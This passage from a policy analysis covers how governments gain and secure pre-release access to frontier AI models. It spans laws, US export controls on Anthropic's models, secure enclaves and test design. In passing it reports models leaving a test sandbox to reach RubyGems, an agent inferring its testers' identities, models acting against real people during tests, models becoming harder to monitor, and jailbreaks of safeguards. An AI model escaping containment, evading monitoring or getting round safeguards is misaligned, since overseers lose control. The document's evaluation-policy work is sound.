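California uses the same threshold, 10^26 operations, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in those assessments. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, a use few other schemes cover. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but it has to rely on the company's account of the model.

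New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither state law would help an agency run its own hacking test, but the agency could use the published reports to decide which models to request and to check whether a company had told two governments the same thing.

In China, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Official guidance from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When reviewers sample 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Companies do much of this testing themselves, but they must also give inspectors technical support. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were putting batches of questions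 to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba.

This gives regulators access to models before release, which the EU cannot clearly demand. However, much of the testing concerns politically forbidden content, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into servers. The rules also do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, including those it uses only internally.

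Britain has no dedicated AI statute, though its institute has some of the most experienced government testers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The clause on inspecting AI companies that the government tabled in October could give it a power of access before any such bill passes.

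### Whether compulsion reveals more or less

Supporters of legal powers can cite cases where voluntary cooperation failed, such as when UK AISI lost early access with Mythos 5.1. The AI Office found the documents it was given voluntarily about the summer's incidents inadequate. Both companies replied to its formal requests, but only the Commission knows whether those replies were better.

The opposing worry is that a company facing a fine tells the regulator only what it must, which is consistent with the reluctance towards the AI Office that RUSI reports. The Act may add to this caution, since a company risks a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer, and its lawyers therefore have good reason to answer the exact question and volunteer nothing. An engineer who might tell a research institute that a model behaved oddly last week would probably not be allowed to put that in a reply to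 the Commission.

According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A legal duty therefore does not guarantee disclosure. But the incident took place before the European Commission could fine anyone, so it is better evidence of how a duty works without a penalty than of how well the Commission's current powers work.

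There is less evidence on lawsuits. The Commission has announced no fine and no demand for access, so companies have had little to challenge. In an EU competition case, the Commission fined Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the Court of Justice did not give its final ruling until 2024. A similar delay would be a problem for testing, because a frontier model can be out of date within months. But a dispute over a fine need not hold up a test. A legal challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so a company ordered to open its model would need to persuade the Court to pause the order. The argument over unreleased models is more likely to cause delay, because a company can deny that the Commission has any power to demand access to them.

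Parliament or Congress could also choose a middle course between a testing institute that relies on voluntary access and a regulator that can fine developers. The law could require developers to open their models to the institute, and bar the institute from passing its findings to a regulator unless they revealed a serious danger. The institute could then count on access, and developers would have less reason to fear it. The regulator would have to find minor breaches by itself, and someone would have to decide what counts as serious, probably while the company was waiting to release the model.

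## Getting access to a model built in another country

A developer's home government can keep a foreign agency from testing a model even when the developer is willing and the agency's own law provides for access. American companies make most of the leading closed models, so the home government is usually that of the United States. It intervened twice in 2026, first with a legal order that covered all foreigners and then with a request aimed at British testers.

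### The export-control directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), UK AISI, the US government and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

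Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

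Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic considered the technique narrow and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

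Anthropic had a great deal to lose, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives shared its view and signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Some evidence from Britain pointed the other way. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that tests safeguards by attacking them, reported "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", according to The Stack. Progress towards a universal jailbreak is not the same as having one, so the two accounts do not contradict each other, and nothing made public suggests that Commerce relied on the British finding. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China would use the flaw to reach Mythos, but these reports are anonymous and unconfirmed.

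### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods and technology from the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied this regulation to every foreign person, and the law firm knows of no precedent for doing so.

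Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under the export rules, the term covers organisations incorporated outside the United States as well as individuals. Under that definition, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let UK AISI or ENISA test either model, although the regulation is not aimed at Britain or the EU.

It is doubtful whether letting somebody use a model counts as an export, since the weights stay on the company's computers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

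The department could answer that a model's replies are enough to copy it, since competitors train their own models on them. This argument is unconvincing, according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat showing such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

According to the same essay, giving a foreigner access to the weights probably does count as releasing technology. The US government therefore has firmer legal grounds to object when a foreign agency asks for white-box access than when the agency only sends queries through an API. For white-box access, the agency may need an export licence as well as the developer's consent.

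On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis of his decision. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, they also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 act. Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls within a week of the lawsuit, so the courts may never rule on the directive.

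### How access came back

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, lobbied Washington for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and US officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely apply to everybody. City AM adds that the administration had reportedly wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether, and had not set out to exclude Britain or Europe. Similarly, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked the company to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If both reports are right, users in allied countries lost access as a side effect of a dispute between a company and its own government, which allied governments could have done little to prevent.

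In a 26 June letter quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He also exempted the partners' foreign employees, so a French engineer at one of these companies could use the model again, but a French government tester could not. The exemption shows that the department could also have exempted named foreign testers.

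The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to American organisations but said it was still coordinating with the government over its international partners.

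In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to important new models, technical staff to work beside their testers, and computing power for the tests. It announced nothing similar for foreign agencies, although it hoped the arrangement might become a template for coordination between countries.

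In July CNBC reported that the US government would have to approve the lists of partners who receive restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, as quoted in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. If CNBC is right, a foreign agency that wants a model like Mythos needs both the company and the US government to agree.

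### The request to let American agencies test first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for American organisations only. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, UK AISI did not get access to test the model before release, which led to fears of growing protectionism. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

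A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly says the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September.

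A senior US official defended the request by saying that the developers are American companies, and told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". In June, however, British testers worked on Fable 5 before its launch, which is hard to reconcile with that statement, although American testers may simply have started earlier. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that President Trump had also said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

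It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. Kommersant dates the request to late September, more than three weeks after the model's launch. But Anthropic had already said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to reach international partners, so officials probably had a say by then. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

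On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Nobody has publicly explained the change. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called it a big win for the UK, which was preparing to argue for international regulation of AI. The win is limited because developers are allowed to share their models but don't have to.

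Early access seems to have resumed. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, UK AISI describes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November. This suggests British testers had the model within a month of the reported reversal, but doesn't show how long they had it or whether American agencies got it first.

### ENISA's three-month wait

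The EU's cybersecurity agency waited much longer than Britain for a model of this kind. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the directive removed it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 1 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic. In the meantime, the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported.

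The Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Selected partners had received the model three months earlier (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). The export controls account for only 18 days of the delay. ENISA waited about ten more weeks after the department lifted them, and neither side has said why. The talks may have been slow, or the US government may have taken a long time to approve a foreign partner.

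The delay made the tests less useful because Anthropic had replaced the model with Mythos 5.1 nine days before the announcement. UK AISI already had Mythos 5 in July, when it discovered the unauthorised actions it later investigated in AISI (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express, so how American companies treat the EU does not fully explain the delay with Mythos.

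### Should the home country go first?

The US official argued that American agencies should test a new model first, so that American systems are secure before partners see it. If the model can find an unknown flaw in the software that controls power stations, a few weeks of early access would let American agencies find the flaw and have it repaired. Each additional organisation with access during those weeks is another place from which the model, or news of the flaw, could leak. This is a reasonable argument for a short head start with a model like Mythos 5.1, which has strong hacking abilities and few users.

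The case for withholding a model from foreign testers is much weaker when the model is about to go on general sale. If British testers have to wait for its release, they get it on the same day as criminals. British hospitals and banks also run much of the same software as American ones, so American agencies would probably want to repair a flaw that UK AISI finds.

Letting the US test first may also leave the second country no time to test. If the US uses the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows and Britain then wants another 30, the developer has to wait two months instead of one. A developer under pressure from rivals will probably release the model after the first month. A rule that America goes first can therefore mean that nobody else tests the model before release, even if officials never intended that.

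Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a cross-border crisis, such as a financial crash, because it weakens the shared evidence and cooperation that governments would need. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process so that countries apply similar standards, instead of having controls imposed on them. Restricting access also has a longer-term drawback for Washington. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski compare frontier models with satellite navigation in a white paper summarised in University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). Europe paid for its own navigation system because the United States might deny others its GPS signal. Woodward and Rogoyski expect unexplained limits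 on AI to lead allies to duplicate American systems in the same way.

These objections apply more strongly to excluding allies than to giving the US a brief head start. The official's reason would justify letting US agencies test a dangerous model alone for a week or two before allied testers join them.

### What a foreign agency can do

Joint testing addresses the American concern most directly, because US officials see the model as early as anyone else and hear about each flaw as the testers find it. It also spares the developer a second round of tests. The British and American institutes tested models jointly twice in 2024. Both governments tested Fable 5 before its launch in 2026, though Anthropic does not say whether they worked together. The White House still made its request in September despite this record. When the tests are classified, joint work would be harder for ENISA than for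 UK AISI, because ENISA serves 27 governments and American officials may not want to share the test questions that widely.

A country could also save time by accepting another's test results, as the EU and the United States already do for many inspections of medicine factories. No such agreement seems to exist yet for frontier models. A British agency would need full details of an American test before it could rely on the result, and it would have to get them in confidence now that CAISI's reports are no longer public. It would still miss any danger that the Americans had not thought to look for.

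Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. For a testing agency, a useful guarantee would exempt its named staff from future export controls, or at least promise notice before access ends. Governments have had little success so far. Washington refused the British exemption in June. The G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that month, and an EU delegation went to Washington to plan a regular dialogue on technology, including frontier models, but neither effort has produced a public guarantee. The EU and several European governments had also just joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, but this evidently did not earn them an exception from the White House's restrictions on access to models.

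The October reversal is the best diplomatic result so far, but the evidence for it is a newspaper report, and it applies to only one institute. The original request came suddenly, and the reversal could end the same way.

Agencies can also offer help that developers want before a launch. UK AISI's team, for example, developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours of getting access. RUSI argues that outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find such faults as models become more sophisticated. Expertise has probably done more than any treaty to get British testers early access, although it did not protect them in September. It can also work against an agency, because publicising a bypass may give the developer's home government a reason to restrict the model. Commerce shut down Fable 5 over a less sweeping bypass than the one Davies's team was working towards.

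The remaining option is to make access for testers a condition of selling in a large market. The EU's legal powers come close to this and may have helped ENISA get access to Mythos 5. Regnier told Axios that the EU's laws were not up for negotiation with Washington. But if the US government forbids a developer to share a model and the EU requires it, the developer has to break US or EU law or withdraw the model from Europe. A market condition also has little force over a model that the developer does not offer in that market. Anthropic, for example, launched Mythos 5.1 only for American organisations.

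## Protecting the company's model and the government's secrets during a test

Even after a developer agrees to a test, or a law requires one, the developer and the agency still have to decide where the model will run and who will hold the test questions. Developers want to keep the weights on their own machines because they fear theft. The agency also has secrets to protect, since a precise question about a nerve agent, or about an unrepaired flaw in a power station's software, reveals what the government knows. Other questions reveal no secrets but lose their value once a developer has seen them.

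In the test with the badly protected server, for example, a description of the flaw may end up in the training data for the developer's next model if the developer keeps transcripts of the ten attempts. Even if the agency hides a new random string, that model may find it because of the description, and its better score would not mean it was better at hacking. This can happen without anyone cheating. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models examined. They know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its questions private.

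There are five main ways to arrange a test, and they differ mostly in which side has to trust the other.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who could read the questions | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special API on the developer's servers | Developer | Agency and developer | Routine |
| Testers on the developer's premises | Developer | Agency and developer | Routine in other industries, little public evidence for frontier models |
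| Developer runs a sealed test | Developer | Agency, and anyone at the developer who opens the seal | No clear public case |
| Model in a government or classified facility | Agency, or a contractor it approves | Agency | Some use in the US, few details public |
| Secure enclave | Developer, with an encrypted copy in the enclave | Agency | Trials |

### Testing on the developer's servers

The developer gives named testers an API with more functions than customers get, such as log-probabilities or fine-tuning. The agency's program sends a prompt to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the result. Charnock and colleagues call this structured access, and it can extend to some white-box methods. In a hacking test, the model can run on the developer's machines while the server it attacks runs on the agency's.

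This is the cheapest arrangement, and the developer's engineers are on hand when something breaks. Anthropic describes daily contact with testers from CAISI and UK AISI during critical phases of their work. The drawback is that every prompt passes through the developer's computers. The agency can ask the developer to keep no logs, but it can't easily check that the developer has complied. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google, says that such promises, backed by contracts, have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. The technical paper on the same project, which Messing and Isaac co-wrote, concedes that these promises could still fail to prevent an accidental leak. Classified questions can't go to an ordinary commercial server.

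An agency can also give away secrets without putting them in a prompt. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. When the model behind such an agent runs on a developer's servers, anything the agent discovers passes through those servers too. Testers should therefore remove names, dates and old files from the test machines before they start.

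### Visiting the developer, or sending it a sealed test

Testers can instead go to the company. Charnock and colleagues list the usual precautions for such visits, including background checks, escorts, on-site reading rooms, and a ban on wireless connections for outsiders' devices. Testers might then read training records and internal reports that the company would never send out, and examine the model's activations on a company machine.

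Visits take up staff time on both sides, and the company may want to inspect any software the testers bring. Visits suit a week of reading better than a long series of hacking attempts. They also do little to protect the agency's secrets, because its questions would run on the company's machines in a building that probably lacks approval for classified work. Charnock and colleagues take their examples from other industries, such as banking and medicines, not from tests of AI models.

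If the agency can't send testers to the developer and the developer can't send the model's weights to the agency, the agency can send the test instead. It encrypts the questions and a scoring program, and the developer runs the package alongside the model and returns the scores. This works only for tests that need no human judgement while they run, since nobody from the agency is there to follow up on a strange answer. Encryption doesn't fully protect the questions, because the computer has to decrypt them before the model can read them, and whoever controls the computer can copy them at that point. It would therefore be wise for the agency to send only questions whose disclosure would do little harm. The agency also has to trust the developer about which model produced the scores.

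### Installing the model in a government facility

When the agency cannot risk its test questions leaking, the company has to bring the model to the government. CAISI's agreements allow for this, and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that such testing would take place. Neither Nextgov nor NIST explains whether the companies hand over a copy of the weights or run the model in an isolated data centre that the government has approved. A company would probably find the isolated data centre much easier to accept.

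In such a facility, cleared staff can use their real questions without the developer seeing them. With the weights on site, they could also fine-tune the model or examine its activations without asking the developer to build special functions. But the developer can no longer watch for misuse, and it may need engineers with security clearances to keep the model running. The agency has to pay for enough computing power and protect a copy of the model that foreign intelligence services would like to steal.

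The agency also becomes responsible for containing the model. During UK AISI's tests in July 2026, models acted against real people and organisations. The institute had set up the test environment itself. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations since then and the work that remained.

### Nuclear secrets and a private model

The best-documented case of using classified knowledge to test a private model is the work of Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile. The work began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year testing in a secure environment whether Claude models could help someone with nuclear weapons. One aim was to find safe ways to use Claude in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear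 chats* (2025). Anthropic's account of the work does not include the NNSA's findings about the models.

The two sides then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmful and harmless ones. They could not share the NNSA's secrets or the conversations of Anthropic's customers with each other. Anthropic explains that the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level the company's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones. It ran these through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the labels. They repeated this process to make the classifier more precise.

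In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The 3.8% of prompts it mislabeled were therefore all harmful, and they made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so about 73% of all the prompts were harmful. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If the total was close to 300, only about 80 were harmless, and with no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4% at 95% confidence.

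Real traffic is very different because very few people who talk to Claude are trying to build a bomb. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about a hundred false alarms for every harmful conversation. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, events in the Middle East had people discussing nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of these conversations. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

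This arrangement protected both sides' secrets but limited what each could check. The classifier can screen only for warning signs the NNSA was willing to share, and Anthropic cannot tell which signs are missing.

### How a secure enclave proves what it is running

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The chip creates a key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. The *Confidential Inference Paper* adds that the operating system cannot read this memory and that the usual tools for watching or pausing a program do not work inside. In principle, a test can run there using the developer's weights and the agency's questions without either side reading the other's.

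Encryption alone is not enough, because the program inside the enclave could send the questions to the developer. Before sending anything, each side needs proof of which program is running, which engineers call attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe it roughly as follows.

1. The chip's manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip. The chip uses it to make a signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signature.
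2. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash.
3. The chip signs a report that contains these hashes. The report also includes a random number that the agency has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new, and an encryption key that ties the agency's connection to this particular enclave.
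4. The agency builds the same software from its published source code, or asks somebody it trusts to do so, and compares the hashes.
5. If they all match, the agency sends its encrypted questions. The developer makes the same checks and sends its weights.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whichever side the two have agreed on, and shuts down.

Matching hashes show that the enclave is running a particular program, but not that the program is harmless, so both sides have to read it first. But the code that runs the model may be a trade secret, and the agency's scoring program may reveal what the agency is looking for. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. The software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none that could send data out of the enclave.

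Enclaves reduce the need for trust but do not remove it, because the chip's manufacturer and the company that runs the computer could defeat the protection by working together.

### Two pilots

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried this with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They used public substitutes instead of real secrets. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019 with up to about 1.5 billion weights, replaced Claude, and five entries from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, replaced the institute's confidential tests.

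A researcher first wrote the test using mock versions of the model and questions, which had the right format but invented contents. Both organisations read and approved the code, and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it on an Nvidia H100 chip and sent the result to the researcher. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The test had five questions, too few to reveal more than almost nothing about a model, and the team reported no score. The team wanted to know whether two organisations could work this way, and found that they could on a very small scale.

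The second pilot, which Google announced in August 2026, used real secrets. AVERI, a non-profit that specialises in AI audits, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the testers could not see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. *Double Blind Evals* does not report how the model scored.

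It also does not give the model's size, but the enclave had a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 such chips, even at one byte per weight and with no memory set aside for the calculations. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that testing the largest models will require clusters of enclaves, which they have not yet built. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in such a cluster could leak information about the model.

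Google's role in the second pilot is a bigger concern for a government. Google owned the model and the cloud it ran on, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Some of the code for running Gemini was also proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the software or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The arrangement probably works well against the accidental leaks that spoil benchmarks. But an agency with classified questions would want protection from a developer actively trying to read them, and for that it should at least insist on another company's cloud, as in the 2024 pilot.

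Attestation can also miss tampering. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reported 28 problems in the enclave system that WhatsApp uses for its AI features. Eight were serious enough that an attacker might have got around the privacy protections. In one case, the system loaded some settings after it had computed the hashes, so an insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to load malicious code without changing the hashes. This also casts doubt on the speculation by Trask, Messing and colleagues that an enclave could stop a model that tampered with its own test environment, because the hash would no longer match. That would work only if the enclave kept checking after start-up and checked the parts that the model had changed.

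A company that cannot see the prompts cannot spot a tester who is collecting answers to train a rival model, so the two sides have to write limits on the number and type of queries into the approved code. According to Charnock and colleagues, everyone involved still has to be online at the same time. Legal agreements and code review now slow these tests more than the hardware does, which reduces speed by less than 5%. CAISI is still at the research stage. It signed an agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to study confidential testing, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

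### Matching risks to controls

Whichever arrangement they choose, the two sides need to agree on what could go wrong and who will prevent it. The Access–Risk Matrix by Hurel and colleagues, published by RUSI in May 2026, is a starting point. It rates how much each kind of access, from simple queries to control of the hardware, adds to seven security risks, and a separate table lists controls. The table below combines the ratings and controls for testers who can fine-tune a model or otherwise alter its internals, which the matrix rates as the most dangerous kind of access.

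| Risk | Main controls | Rating when testers can alter the model |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Enclaves, systems that block copying, session logs | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Access limited to the task, review of query patterns | Not applicable |
| Tampering with the model | None listed | High |
| Bypassing the safeguards | Fine-tuning in a sealed-off environment, limited testing time, rules on disclosure | High |
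| Accidental exposure | Secure workspaces, staff training, duty to report incidents | Medium |
| Stolen log-in details | Multifactor log-in, hardware security keys, minimal permissions | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the test | Accounts that expire automatically, closing checklists | High |

An agency might want to fine-tune a model to find out whether its developer really removed dangerous biological knowledge. Before the test, the developer would vet the testers and give each one a hardware key and an account limited to fine-tuning and querying the model. These measures would address most of the risk from stolen log-ins.

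The testers then work in a sealed-off environment where they can't download anything, while the developer logs their sessions. The matrix rates theft as only a medium risk here, but a thief would get a model whose safeguards the testers had already removed. It rates tampering as high because someone who can change a model can also plant a hidden trigger in it. Hurel and colleagues list no controls for tampering. The obvious one is for the developer to give the testers a separate copy that never serves customers and delete it afterwards.

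If the dangerous knowledge comes back, the testers have made a model that could help someone build a weapon. The matrix treats such use as an outcome of the other risks and rates it high. The suggested controls include a requirement to tell the developer about a dangerous ability within an agreed number of hours. A report or transcript left in the wrong folder could also expose the finding, so the testers need secure storage for their results and an agreed way to report a leak. When the test ends, the accounts should expire automatically, and someone should check that they have, because a forgotten account would still let an intruder change the model.

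The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from a count of incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Because the framework leaves out government regulators, it has no category for a developer that reads a government's test questions, so an agency has to add that risk itself. In the biology test, the agency's fine-tuning examples would show the developer which knowledge the government considers most dangerous. The agency should therefore decide before the test whether those examples may appear in the developer's logs.

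## Running the test and reporting the result

Before starting the ten attempts to find the hidden string, testers should write down what they want to learn and which score would worry them, because people who set a threshold after seeing the results can easily pick one that suits them. A large test also produces many results to choose from. Suppose a new model is no better at hacking than the last one, and an agency compares the two on 20 separate skills with a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An agency that named the two or three most important skills in advance would be much less likely to report a danger that does not exist.

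### From the first prompt to the score

The testers next check which model they are testing. A developer can change a model or its settings without changing its name, so the testers can ask it the same few hundred harmless questions on the first and last days of testing. If the two scores differ by more than chance would explain, something behind the API has changed. They can also ask the public version the same questions when it comes out, to check whether it differs from the model they tested.

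Elicitation usually takes most of the effort. In the server test, the model needs a command line, somewhere to keep notes, enough time and several attempts. The testers also have to read through the failed attempts, because a model that writes commands in a format the testing software rejects will score zero however well it can hack. In a similar case, the version of OpenAI's o1 that US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The two institutes adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

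A score of 70% means little until the testers run older models on the same tasks with the same tools. Comparing models with people is harder, since experts are expensive and a hacking task may take them days, so testers often estimate how long a person would need. UK AISI did this when it measured how well models solve mathematics problems without writing down their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Both times are estimates, so the size of the jump is probably more informative than either number.

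The agency should ask for the developer's own results, preferably after finalizing its own so that the company's numbers do not influence them. If the company's engineers reached 60% on a similar task and the agency reached 20%, the agency probably did a poor job of elicitation. If the agency scored higher, the company should explain the difference. Agreement is also useful, especially when the tests differ. For example, UK AISI found in 2026 that new models were becoming harder to monitor, and 凤凰网 notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported the same about Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra.

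The written result should give the number of attempts, a range instead of a single score, and whatever the testers lacked, such as time or fine-tuning access. A reader who knows the testers had one week and no fine-tuning access will treat "we found no dangerous ability" with suitable caution.

### The joint tests of 2024

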